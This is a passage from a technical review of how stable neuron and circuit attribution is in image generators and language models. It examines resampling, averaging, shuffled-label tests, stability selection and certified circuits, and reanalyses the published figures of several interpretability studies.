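The second stage can also make the list depend on the order of testing. Suppose switching off either neuron A or neuron B is enough to stop the copying, and both are off. If NeMo tests A first, the copying doesn't return, so it discards A and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A. The seeds, the prompt and the model are the same in both cases, but the lists have no neuron in common. This assumes that each discarded neuron is switched back on before the next test.

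Some neurons recurred across prompts. Two neurons in the first value layer accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts, one of them mainly for pictures of people and the other for podcast covers. Hintersdorf and colleagues also ran the search on 500 ordinary prompts, where it should have found nothing. It returned no neurons for 442 of them but a median of 62 for the other 58, so the search can return a long list even when there is no memorized image.

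### Two methods that remove weights

Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether CAD selects the same weights from another set of generated images. They used seed 0 for all their benchmark images. Those benchmarks show that the weights CAD selected work, but a different selection might work as well.

Nguyen and colleagues report two separate experiments in which they removed promoting weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the results differ. After they removed the weights for "French horn", a classifier still recognised a French horn in 4.4% of images in one experiment and 0.6% in the other. For "church", the figures were 1.6% and 3.0%. The averages over ten objects were close, at 1.82% and 1.58%. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the differences, which could come from the selected weights, the generated images or the settings.

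ConceptPrune resets the seed, which leaves the same question open. Two other groups have used the method to remove parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4's images. After pruning, a classifier still found a parachute in 30.0% of Nguyen and colleagues' images, down from 96.2%, and in 6.5% of Li and colleagues' images, down from 76.5%. The groups used different prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues had to choose one selection threshold because the original paper gave no value for it. The gap between their results therefore can't be attributed to different seeds or different lists of weights.

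A proper seed test would take little time with either method. Nguyen and colleagues found that editing one object took about 66 seconds with CAD and 230 seconds with ConceptPrune, so ten searches with new seeds would take about 11 and 38 minutes, respectively.

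## What repeated samples show in language models

Researchers have directly tested the stability of single-neuron attribution in language models, but not in image generators. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* scored the MLP neurons of two Gemma 4 models on several generations that had fallen into a loop. The top-100 lists from any two generations shared only about a tenth of their neurons in one model and a fifth in the other. Other studies have repeated attribution many more times for connections between components, and their results help explain why such lists disagree.

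### Six loops from each Gemma model

The researchers ran eight prompts that asked for long lists, such as every episode of a television series or all 88 constellations. They used seeds 0 to 7 and a temperature of 0.7, with the model's reasoning mode switched on. A program flagged a loop if the text ended with the same 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row, or if four consecutive list entries were identical. For each model, they then kept six flagged generations that looped again in software that could compute gradients.

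The smaller model, E4B, looped only six times in 64 generations, so the test probably includes every loop it produced. Two generations from the larger model, 31B, stopped looping in the second library, and both came from the constellations prompt. The results therefore describe only loops that persist in both libraries.

The researchers scored every neuron in one layer by gradient times activation:

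Δᵢ = −Σₚ aᵢ(p) · ∂log P(t)/∂aᵢ(p)

Here t is the token that continues the loop, P(t) is its probability, and the sum runs over positions p in the text. A strongly negative score means that setting neuron i to zero should make t less likely. The table shows the average agreement between pairs of loops. The layer widths follow from the paper's neuron counts, and the chance level is 100 divided by the width.

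| | E4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 10,240 | about 21,500 |
| Top-100 overlap expected by chance | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Top-100 overlap, same prompt | 0.097 | 0.205 |
| Top-100 overlap, different prompts | 0.081 | 0.198 |
| Rank correlation, same prompt | 0.056 | 0.122 |
| Rank correlation, different prompts | 0.007 | 0.138 |

Two loops from the same prompt shared about 10 of their top 100 neurons in E4B (about 10 times the chance level) and about 20 in 31B (about 44 times). The researchers don't define overlap. If their figures are Jaccard indices, the lists shared about 18 neurons in E4B and 34 in 31B, still fewer than half.

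In E4B, the correlation between different prompts was 0.007, which two unrelated rankings of 10,240 neurons could easily produce. Yet the same pairs of loops shared eight times as many top neurons as random lists would. The order of most neurons was therefore close to random, with some agreement at the top.

Neurons that dropped out of the top 100 often ranked far lower. To build an edit for 31B, the researchers combined the top 1,000 neurons for a prompt about *Firefly* with the top 100 for a prompt about *The Wire*. The two lists shared 38 neurons. The other 62 of the top 100 for *The Wire* were outside the top 5% of the layer for *Firefly*, so small shifts in rank near the cut-off can't explain most of the change.

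The choice of layer may have lowered the agreement. The researchers picked one layer per model because removing a component there had the strongest effect on an earlier loop. When they repeated that test on the six loops, the chosen layer did not have the strongest effect on any of them in either model. The neuron rankings therefore come from layers where the true effects may be small compared with the error. Rankings from the strongest layer might agree more, if that layer is the same for every loop.

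### Why using the same prompt helped so little

Pairs of loops from the same prompt shared on average only 1.6 more neurons than pairs from different prompts in E4B, and 0.7 more in 31B. In 31B, the rank correlation was slightly higher for pairs from different prompts. Differences this small could be due to chance, because six loops make only 15 pairs, only some of which come from the same prompt, and the pairs are not independent, since each loop appears in five of them.

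There is also a reason to expect a small difference. The score measures a neuron's effect on one particular token, and the seed can change which token the loop repeats. When the researchers zeroed three neurons in E2B, another Gemma 4 model, four seeds still looped on the constellations prompt, and different seeds repeated different names. A neuron that promotes one name may not promote another, even on the same prompt. The neurons that recur may support repetition in general or may have large activations in any text. Either kind would recur about as often across prompts as across samples from one prompt.

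Loops also make this kind of score unreliable. The gradient of log P(t) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − P(t), so it almost disappears once the model is nearly certain of the next token, as it tends to be in an established loop. A position where the probability is 0.9 can contribute as much to the total as a hundred positions where it is 0.999. The total may depend on a few positions where the model was less certain, and those positions differ from loop to loop. Because the test compares only approximate scores, it can't distinguish this error from real differences in which neurons sustain each loop.

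The higher agreement in 31B may come from the type of loop. That model mostly repeated a phrase word for word, whereas E4B usually continued the numbering of a list while the entries became identical. Word-for-word repetition gives the network nearly the same input each time, which could make the scores more alike.

Averaging over more loops should make the rankings more stable. If the scores from two loops correlate at r, the averages from two separate sets of n loops correlate at about

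nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Reaching a correlation of 0.8 would take about 25 loops in each set for 31B (r = 0.138) and about 67 for a single E4B prompt (r = 0.056). Across E4B prompts (r = 0.007), it would take more than 560, and the true number could be far higher because that correlation is indistinguishable from zero. These estimates are rough because the formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. They still suggest that the contrast with Wilam's overlap of 0.872 for the for loop comes partly from averaging, since each of his lists used 720 prompts.

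### Exact scores vary too

Méloux and colleagues patched each connection of GPT-2 small separately on each prompt to measure, without approximation, how much its importance varies. In the text of their results, they mention only the name task (completing "John gave a drink to"), but their figures also cover the year task (continuing a range of years), and they mention both tasks in their limitations.

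Part of the apparent instability of attribution patching comes from underestimating the effects. Its coefficients of variation were often above 1, compared with about 0.5 for these exact scores. Its scores generally had both lower means and lower standard deviations than the exact ones, but the means fell further. For example, a connection with an exact mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 might get a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 from attribution patching. The coefficient would rise from 0.5 to 1.3 even though the scores are less spread out.

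Circuits have another source of instability besides the cut-off. The search usually removes connections that are no longer on a path from the input to the output, so losing one connection can remove several others. This doesn't happen with a top-100 list of neurons, so a low Jaccard index for circuits doesn't imply an equally low one for neurons.

### Why bootstrap samples agreed less than new datasets

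Méloux and colleagues repeated the search for circuits in GPT-2 small and in two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one trained further to follow instructions. They used the name and year tasks and a verb task, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for each combination they report.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
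|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verbs | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verbs | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Verbs | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

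The five rows with all three results average 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The gap between bootstrap samples and new datasets is therefore wider in these rows than in the overall averages of 0.561 and 0.790.

The last row is doubtful because the paper reports two results for these circuits that can't both be true: a KL divergence of zero, which means the circuit and the full model produce identical probabilities, and different answers from the two on 6% to 8% of prompts. Without this row, the average is 0.50 for bootstrap samples and 0.76 for new datasets.

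Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections vary with sampling noise while the general mechanism stays the same when the prompts change. This can't be the whole explanation, because a new dataset contains as much sampling noise as a bootstrap sample of the same size. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, but the average score over n prompts has a variance of about σ²/n in both cases, where σ² is the variance of the scores between prompts. Any real difference between the new datasets should further lower the agreement between their results.

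The new datasets may have been larger, or the data or settings may have differed in other ways. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error of each average and make the circuits agree more. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits for the name task gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts with bootstrap samples, but on only 15% with new datasets. Drawing the same prompts in different proportions is very unlikely to produce such a large gap. Bootstrap samples and new datasets gave similar error rates on both the verb and year tasks, but the difference in the Jaccard index was smaller on the verb task and still large on the year task, so no single explanation fits every row. Drawing bootstrap samples from one of the new datasets, with the same number of prompts, would show whether resampling itself matters.

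Individual pairs also varied widely around these averages. For the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, the mean over pairs of bootstrap circuits was 0.39 and the standard deviation was 0.33. The two circuits were therefore nearly identical in some pairs and had almost nothing in common in others. With new datasets, the standard deviation was 0.11.

Under bootstrap resampling, GPT-2 small gave more stable circuits for names than either Llama model, and instruction training made little difference on average. Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models. But they compared only two model families, so the difference could also come from architecture or circuit size. In the Gemma test, by contrast, the larger model had more stable neurons.

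### Changing a single setting

The circuits can also change when the prompts stay the same. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found two circuits for the year task that shared only three connections, although one had 10 and the other had 28. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, and the difference in size meant it could not have exceeded 0.36.

The two searches differed in two settings. One took the median of the scores and used activations from an altered prompt as replacements, while the other took the sum and used average activations. The published sizes and indices show that the choice between median and sum mattered more. A third search took the sum but used the altered prompt, and all 16 of its connections were also in the circuit of 28. Changing only the replacement activations therefore removed 12 connections and added none. The median circuit shares only three connections with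 the circuit of 28, so it can share at most three with the circuit of 16, although those two searches differed only in whether they took the median or the sum.

The same change from sum to median had very different effects on the three tasks:

| Task | Connections with the sum | Connections with the median | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 25 | 21 | 21 |
| Names | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Years | 16 | 10 | at most 3 |

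If the scores are combined over prompts, as the paper's description suggests, a connection with a large effect on only a few prompts can make the list when ranked by the sum but not when ranked by the median. The two rules would disagree most about such connections. Comparing rankings by mean and by median is a quick way to check for the same pattern in neurons, since it requires no further runs of the model.

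The circuits for names and verbs also gave a different answer from the full model on about 70% to 80% of prompts, so disagreement between them reveals little about how the model performs those tasks. The two circuits for the year task, with 10 and 28 connections, had much lower and nearly equal error rates, 20% and 19%, even though they shared few connections.

The circuits a researcher finds also depend on how the input is altered. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the input vectors of GPT-2 small, the circuits changed with the strength of the noise. Repeated samples are therefore comparable only if the researcher alters each of them in the same way.

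### A better score, the same prompts

Wu and colleagues reduced some of this instability by changing the score alone. The usual method, EAP-IG, moves the whole input in small steps from the altered prompt to the original one and records the gradient at each step. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

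Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here gₖ is the gradient and aₖ is the activation at step k. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The output changes by 0.9. CEAP also gives 0.9, but EAP-IG gives 0.5. This problem doesn't arise in the earlier integrated gradients example because the neuron's own activation moved in equal steps.

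Wu and colleagues drew four separate sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and used both methods to find a circuit from each set. They tested each sentence template separately in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped between sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. Since both methods used the same prompts and models, any improvement in overlap must come from the score. Some of the variation between samples is therefore measurement error that a better method can remove. Four sets give only six pairs to compare, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

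### Different wordings

Wu and colleagues then found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates. For the verb task, these single-prompt circuits overlapped substantially within each of the two groups of templates but hardly at all between them. Single samples can therefore agree well when the wording, the kind of answer and the altered word stay much the same, which they do not in the Gemma loops.

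Wu and colleagues interpret the two groups as evidence that the model uses redundant algorithms for one task. The groups may also arise partly because the templates alter words in different positions. The altered noun is the last word before the verb in "The nouns said the noun", but it comes first in "The noun from the nouns", where attention has to carry its number to the end of the sentence. Attribution measures the effect of the altered word, so it would identify different connections for these sentences even if the model handled agreement the same way in both. Altering the same position in every template would help separate the two explanations, although few templates allow this.

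Training a model so that most of its weights are zero makes its circuits smaller, and might also make it use the same circuit for every wording of a task. Wu and colleagues tested this on models trained to write code, with tasks such as choosing the closing quotation mark. As the number of non-zero weights fell, circuits for different wordings of a task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. On the quotation task, the two kinds of overlap were similar. The increase in overlap between wordings may therefore only mean that the model has fewer connections to use for any task.

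They also examined how well a circuit works on individual prompts. Their measure of error is

U = |1 − Q(circuit)/Q(model)|

where Q is the change in the output when the altered prompt is replaced by the original. If Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, U is 20. If the values are 0.80 and 0.60, U is 0.25, although the gap is 0.20 in both cases. The most extreme errors, of 20 or more, mostly came from prompts on which the model itself hardly responded. A large U on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the circuit for that prompt is wrong.

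Prompts with a weak response also had flatter rankings, with less of the total score in the top connections. If neurons behave the same way, a top-100 list from a prompt that barely expresses the concept will be less stable than one from a clear example, because more neurons have scores near the cut-off. A researcher could check this by recording the strength of the output alongside each list.

### Units that keep coming back

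Even when average agreement is low, a few units can recur almost every time. Méloux and colleagues counted how often each connection appeared in 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small, found with different data and settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections ever appeared. The published frequencies imply that the circuits had at least 56 connections on average, and 330 random selections of 56 connections would have included about 14,000 different ones.

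Four connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, according to the published list, though the caption of a related figure gives seven. The most frequent, at 91.5%, runs from the second-to-last MLP block to the output. Below the top four, the frequencies decline gradually, reaching 49% at the fiftieth connection, with no clear boundary between a core group and the rest. But the circuits differed in size, which could produce a gradual decline even if every search ranked the connections in the same order.

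In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for concepts in Google's Gemma-2-2B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from the model's internal state, for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They traced which features raised each probe's score on each of 100 prompts per concept. These features come from a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the output of the MLP blocks using a small number of active units, and are neither neurons nor connections.

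The resulting graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues conclude that many different circuits share a stable core. The attribution target was also more stable than in the Gemma 4 test, because each concept's probe measures the same direction at a given layer in every prompt, while each loop can have its own target token.

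However, the comparison favours recurring features. Palit and colleagues appear to have selected and counted the predictive features on the same prompts. A feature that is present in a share p of the prompts and shifts the score by b explains b²p(1 − p) of the variance, so a feature present in half of the prompts explains about 25 times as much as one that causes the same shift in 1 prompt out of 100. Selecting good predictors therefore largely excludes rare features, whether or not the model has a stable core. Counting the selected features on new prompts would avoid some of this bias, and comparing them with other common features would be a stricter test than comparing them with random ones.

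Some of the recurring features also had little to do with the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of the 100 prompts, but it was about equally active for positive and negative film reviews, so it probably responds to the type of text. One feature for reasoning appeared in 71 prompts and never in the contrasting set of factual questions, but it responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", a common form of question in the dataset. By contrast, a toxicity feature present in about half of the prompts responded to insults about people's intelligence, which is much closer to the concept.

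Palit and colleagues also report a Jaccard index of about 0.9 between graphs from neighbouring layers for the same prompt. This shows that the graph changes little from layer to layer, but it isn't evidence of stability across prompts.

### A fixed core or a changing selection

The lists from the Gemma 4 loops share many more neurons than random lists would, so pure noise across all neurons can't explain the overlap. But the average overlap fits both patterns described in the section on measuring agreement. About 10 neurons in E4B and 20 in 31B might appear on every list, or each list might be a different selection from a larger group of about 1,000 neurons in E4B and 500 in 31B.

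The results for connections and features make a small core plausible, but they involve other units and, in one case, a selection that favours recurrence. For the Gemma neurons, counting how many appear on all six lists would show whether there is a fixed core or each list is a random selection from the larger group. A fixed core would give about 10 neurons in E4B and 20 in 31B, while random selection would give averages of only about 0.001 and 0.03. The researchers publish only the average overlap between pairs of lists.

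## Separating what recurs from what one sample adds

A list computed from one sample mixes neurons that would appear again in other samples with neurons that happened to score highly once. Whether the Gemma lists have a fixed core is one case of this problem. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher can average many samples, count how often each neuron recurs, or subtract what appears without the concept. Any of these methods can produce a stable list of the wrong neurons if the samples share something besides the concept.

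### How many samples to average

The estimates for the Gemma loops used the Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from research on how long a test must be to give consistent marks. Solved for the number of samples, it becomes

n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Here r is the correlation between the scores from two single samples, and R is the desired correlation between two independent averages of n samples each. The same-prompt correlation is 0.056 in E4B and 0.122 in 31B, so reaching R = 0.9 would take about 152 loops per average in E4B and 65 in 31B. Each such average would correlate at about 0.95 (the square root of 0.9) with the average over all possible loops.

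When r is small, a slight error in estimating it greatly changes the number of loops needed. If the true correlation in E4B is 0.03, each average needs 291 loops, but if it is 0.10, each needs only 81. Six loops are too few to distinguish between these values, so it makes sense to run a few dozen samples, estimate r again and then decide how many more to collect.

The formula also assumes that the samples are interchangeable, meaning that any two are related to the same degree. Loops from different prompts may break this assumption. Let r_s be the correlation between two loops from the same prompt and r_d the correlation between loops from different prompts. If a researcher averages n loops from one prompt and n from another, the two averages correlate at about

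n · r_d / (1 + (n − 1) · r_s)

In E4B, r_s is 0.056 and r_d is 0.007. Averages over 152 loops from each of two prompts would correlate at only 0.11, and adding more loops could not raise this above r_d/r_s, or 0.125. Averaging over seeds would give a stable ranking for each prompt, but the two rankings would have little in common. However, the 0.007 estimate is very uncertain, and in 31B the two correlations were about equal, which suggests no such limit. CeFlune's average over 60 seeds could have the same limitation, because all 60 use one prompt.

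The top-100 list can be unstable even when R is high, because R describes the whole ranking. An average score also doesn't show whether a neuron scores consistently across samples. A neuron that scores 0.5 in each of 100 samples has the same average as one that scores 50 in a single sample and 0 in the other 99, but counting how many samples each neuron appears in distinguishes them.

### Keeping the neurons that recur

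In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues look for neurons that recur across differently worded prompts for the same fact. Each type of fact, such as a country's capital, has 8.6 prompt templates on average. For each prompt, they select the neurons with attribution scores above 20% of the highest score, then keep only those selected for more than a set share of the prompts. They assume that all the prompts share the neurons for the fact, while the neurons for grammar or particular words differ from prompt to prompt.

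The second half of this assumption fails when the prompts all share something other than the fact. For example, every prompt about the capital of Ireland mentions Ireland and calls for the name of a city. When Dai and colleagues applied the same rule to plain activations instead of integrated gradients, they again found about four neurons per fact. But two facts of different types then shared an average of 1.92 neurons, nearly half of those chosen for each fact, compared with 0.09 under integrated gradients.

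The short lists also result partly from how the threshold was set. It started at 70% of the prompts and moved up or down in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. If the prompts for a type of fact shared few neurons, the threshold fell until enough neurons passed. A list of four neurons is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact in four neurons, and readers need the final threshold to judge how consistently those four appeared.

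Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether paraphrases of the same fact share neurons. For each fact, they divided the number of neurons found for more than one paraphrase by the number found for any paraphrase. They called a fact inconsistent if this score was below a fixed threshold. Under all three attribution methods, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. In LLaMA3-8b, even the consistent facts had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

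This score can be low even when the same core neurons recur in every paraphrase. Suppose each of nine paraphrases yields the same four neurons plus ten that no other paraphrase yields. The score is 4/94, or about 0.04, although the sharing rule would find exactly the four neurons that recur.

The editing results are stronger evidence against a shared core. Chen and colleagues tried to erase a fact by zeroing the weights of the neurons found for one prompt. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, their success score was 0.34 on that prompt and 0.04 on its paraphrases. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. The neurons for one prompt include any that all the paraphrases share, so erasing an important shared core should have affected the paraphrases too. For the inconsistent facts, there are probably few important neurons for the sharing rule to find.

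### A limit on chance recurrence

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability Selection*, give a limit on how many items recur by chance. They designed their procedure for choosing variables in a statistical model, but it also works for neurons. The researcher repeatedly draws a random half of the samples, makes a list of q neurons from each half, and keeps every neuron that appears on at least a share π of the lists. If there are p neurons in total, the expected number of false selections is at most

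q² / ((2π − 1)p)

For the 10,240 neurons in an E4B layer, with lists of 100, the limit is about 1.2 when π = 0.9 and 4.9 when π = 0.6.

The limit comes from comparing two halves that share no samples:

1. If a noise neuron is no more likely to make the list than any other neuron, it appears on the list from one half with a probability of at most q/p. The halves are independent, so it appears on both lists with a probability of at most (q/p)².
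2. A neuron on 90% of the lists is missing from 10% of them. These absences can affect at most 20% of the pairs of halves, so the neuron is on both lists in at least 80% of pairs. In general, this share is 2π − 1.
3. A neuron that is on both lists with an average probability of (q/p)² reaches a share of 2π − 1 with a probability of at most (q/p)² / (2π − 1). Multiplying by the p neurons gives the limit.

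The limit holds only if the samples are independent, the scoring method does at least as well as random choice, and all noise neurons are equally likely to be selected. The last condition often fails, as it does for chance overlap between lists. If only 1,000 of the 10,240 neurons ever appear in a list, p is effectively 1,000 and the limit rises to 12.5. A researcher can check for this by counting how many different neurons appear in the lists for unrelated concepts.

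The images are also not independent in the design with ten prompts and ten seeds. A researcher can draw half of the prompts, with all of their images, but that leaves only ten prompts to draw from, and both halves still share the same seeds.

The threshold π has to be above one half because a single extreme sample is in half of the draws. If that sample alone is enough to put a neuron on the list, the neuron appears on about 50% of the lists. With two such samples out of 100, the share is about 75%, and with four it is about 94%, which passes a threshold of 0.9. A neuron that matters in only four images out of 100 could then count as stable. Ranking neurons by median rather than mean score in each half would prevent this, but it would also exclude neurons that matter in a real minority of cases.

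The limit applies only to false selections, so it does not show how many relevant neurons the procedure missed. It also needs to be compared with the number of neurons that pass. An expected count of 1.2 false selections matters little if 40 neurons pass, but a great deal if only two do.

### Testing what is left after subtraction

Averaging and counting both keep neurons that are active in every picture. Subtracting each neuron's average activation in matched pictures without the parachute removes them, but leaves some noise. Even if a neuron doesn't respond to parachutes, its averages with and without the parachute will differ slightly because the pictures differ.

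A shuffled-label test measures this noise. The researcher pools the samples, assigns the labels "with" and "without" at random, recalculates every score and repeats this many times. For matched pairs, she swaps the labels at random within each pair. To test individual neurons, she can record the largest score from each shuffle and keep only the neurons whose real scores exceed the 95th percentile of those maxima. The threshold must be this strict because, among 147,456 neurons, the largest score is usually more than four standard errors above zero even when every score is pure noise.

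The shuffling has to keep related samples together. In the design with ten prompts and ten seeds, each prompt affects ten of the 100 differences. With the variances used earlier (0.09 for prompts, 0.04 for seeds and 0.16 for the rest), the true standard error of the average difference is 0.12. Swapping labels separately for each pair of images gives scores with a standard deviation of only about 0.05, so many noise neurons would pass. Swapping all ten pairs for a prompt together gives about 0.10, much closer to the true value, and leaves 1,024 possible arrangements.

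A split-half test uses only samples that contain the concept. The researcher divides them at random and treats one half as if it lacked the concept, so any difference between the halves comes from variation among samples that all contain it. If the original sets with and without the concept have the same size and spread, this difference is about 1.4 times as noisy as the difference between those sets, because each half has half as many samples. This makes the test slightly stricter than necessary.

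Both tests remove every systematic difference between the two sets, whatever its cause. A neuron that responds to the person hanging from the parachute would therefore still pass if there is no person in the comparison pictures.

### Concept profiles for Python

Wilam combines averaging, subtraction and null tests in what he calls a calibrated concept profile, which contains one number for each neuron in OpenCoder-1.5B. He draws three sets of prompts from his declared distribution. For the for loop, set A contains loops. Set B contains the same word in strings, comments, names and comprehensions. Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any particular construct. The profile entry for neuron i is

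πᵢ = mean over A of (aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ − mean over B of (aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation at the word "for", and μᵢ and σᵢ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation in set C at the same kind of position. An entry of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop by two of its ordinary standard deviations more than to the word alone.

Dividing by σᵢ makes neurons with different scales comparable. A difference of 0.5 is five standard deviations for a neuron with σᵢ = 0.1, but only 0.05 standard deviations for one with σᵢ = 10. The result depends on which activations are used as the baseline. When Wilam merged some of his 20 kinds of position (four types of token in each fifth of the prompt), the resulting lists overlapped with the originals by a median of only 0.73 to 0.87, depending on which kinds he merged.

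To measure noise, he draws sets A and B twice and calculates the distance between the two profiles:

d = √(2(1 − cos))

This distance, about 0.17 for a cosine of 0.986, is the noise unit for that construct. The table gives his main results for the fully pretrained model.

| Test | Constructs tested | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two draws | 188 | 0.986 |
| Prompts needed for a cosine of 0.99 with the profile from all 720 | 31 | 56 |
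| Size of the real profile relative to shuffled labels | 31 | 10.7 times |
| Size of the real profile relative to split halves | 31 | 12.8 times |
| Shift when the mix of prompts changes | 188 | 2.34 noise units |

Both null tests measure size as the square root of the summed squares of the layer 12 entries and compare it with the 95th percentile of the null results. Wilam used only 20 null results per construct, so this percentile depends on the one or two largest. That hardly matters, because even the lowest ratios were 7.2 for shuffled labels and 6.0 for split halves. The tests show that the profile as a whole is far larger than noise. They don't test whether a particular neuron belongs on the list, and the lists are less stable than the profiles. For the for loop, the two profiles have a cosine of 0.984, but about 940 of the 7,373 neurons on one list are missing from the other.

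The convergence result can overstate stability, because the 56 prompts are part of the 720 they are compared with. The for loop needed 120 prompts, the next number Wilam tried. If the prompts were interchangeable, the for-loop result would imply a cosine of at least 0.996 between two separate draws of 720. The measured cosine was 0.984, which puts the two profiles about twice as far apart as expected. Prompts within a draw may share something that differs between draws, or the convergence test may have varied only the prompts with loops and kept set B fixed, which would leave out the noise from B.

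The profiles also depend on the mix of prompts. When Wilam reweighted the recorded factors, the median profile moved by 2.34 noise units, more than twice the effect of drawing new prompts, and only four of the 188 moved by less than one unit. Most of the pattern remained, with a median cosine of 0.91 between the new profiles and the originals. A researcher who chose other proportions would therefore get an equally repeatable but measurably different profile.

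Two further results show the same dependence. The list for indented "for" loops overlaps by only 0.494 with the list for loops at the start of a line, where "for" is a different token. Redrawing the prompts gives a list that overlaps with the original by 0.850 for indented loops and 0.837 for the others. The list for "the for loop" therefore depends on how many of the loops are indented. Correcting for the mismatch in companion code between sets A and B also moved the profile, by 2.95 noise units for the for loop and 5.50 for Python's "with" statement.

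The noise unit also leaves out variation between cores, since both draws use the same eight. Wilam's scheme allows 1,280 cores for the for loop, so a new choice of eight would probably change the profile more than a new draw of names and surroundings does. For 33 of the 188 constructs, even the intervals from his bootstrap over the cores were too narrow by a factor of more than 1.5. A more direct test would compare a profile from four of the cores in one draw with a profile from the other four in the second draw. He stored the average activations for each core, so this would not require running the model again.

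All of these results come from one model and one programming language. They still set a useful standard for a study of parachutes or repetition loops, because each figure comes with a comparison showing how large it would be by chance or after a redraw. The next section covers Wilam's test of whether removing the listed neurons changed the model's predictions.

### Sets of labels for one neuron

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* applies resampling to the reverse question of which concept a given neuron represents. The researchers draw 100 bootstrap samples from a set of test images and run a labelling method on each. They then collect labels, from most to least frequent, until they cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. A neuron labelled "bird" in 70 runs and "feather" in 26 keeps both labels.

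The study tested two labelling methods on three image classifiers. NetDissect compares the places where a neuron is active with regions people have marked in the images. CLIP-Dissect compares the neuron's activations across images with those of a model trained to match images and text. The table shows how often the most frequent label came up and how many labels were needed to cover 90% of the runs.

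| Classifier | NetDissect: top label | NetDissect: labels for 90% | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

NetDissect is more stable than the other method on two of the classifiers but much less stable than it on the third, so stability depends on the combination of method and model. Different labels can be near-synonyms, which would make a neuron look less stable than it is.

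The paper includes a guarantee that the set contains the right label if that label is among the candidates and matches the neuron better than any other by a fixed margin. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent experiments with the same error rate. But the bootstrap samples all come from one collection of images, and if those images are misleading, most of the runs will give the same wrong label. The published formula also gives a lower guarantee to a set that covers more runs, and a guarantee of zero to one that covers all 100, although enlarging a set can't make it less likely to contain the right label. The sets are still useful for describing how much the label varies on these images.

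The same procedure could describe which neuron ranks first for a concept. A researcher could repeatedly resample the parachute pictures and report the smallest set of neurons that accounts for 95% of the first-place rankings, instead of naming a single neuron. A set of two neurons would support a much stronger claim than a set of 60.

### Certificates against small changes in the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, also take votes over subsamples, but their aim is a guarantee that holds for any small change to the dataset. They delete each example with probability p_del, run an existing search for neurons or connections on what is left, and repeat this many times. A component is certified as part of the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and certified as outside if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains. The guarantee covers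 up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and the brackets mean rounding down.

The formula follows from the chance that the deletions remove every edited example, which is at least p_del^r for r edits. When this happens, the search receives the same data as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p_del^r. If the share was above τ, it stays above one half as long as p_del^r is at least 1.5 − τ.

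With τ = 0.9 and p_del = 0.9, the guarantee covers four edits, and each run uses about a tenth of the examples. Covering more edits requires using less data per run. To protect against the replacement of all 100 pictures in a dataset, p_del would have to be above 0.993, which leaves less than one picture per run on average. A certificate can therefore protect a list against a few odd or mislabelled examples, but not against a completely new sample.

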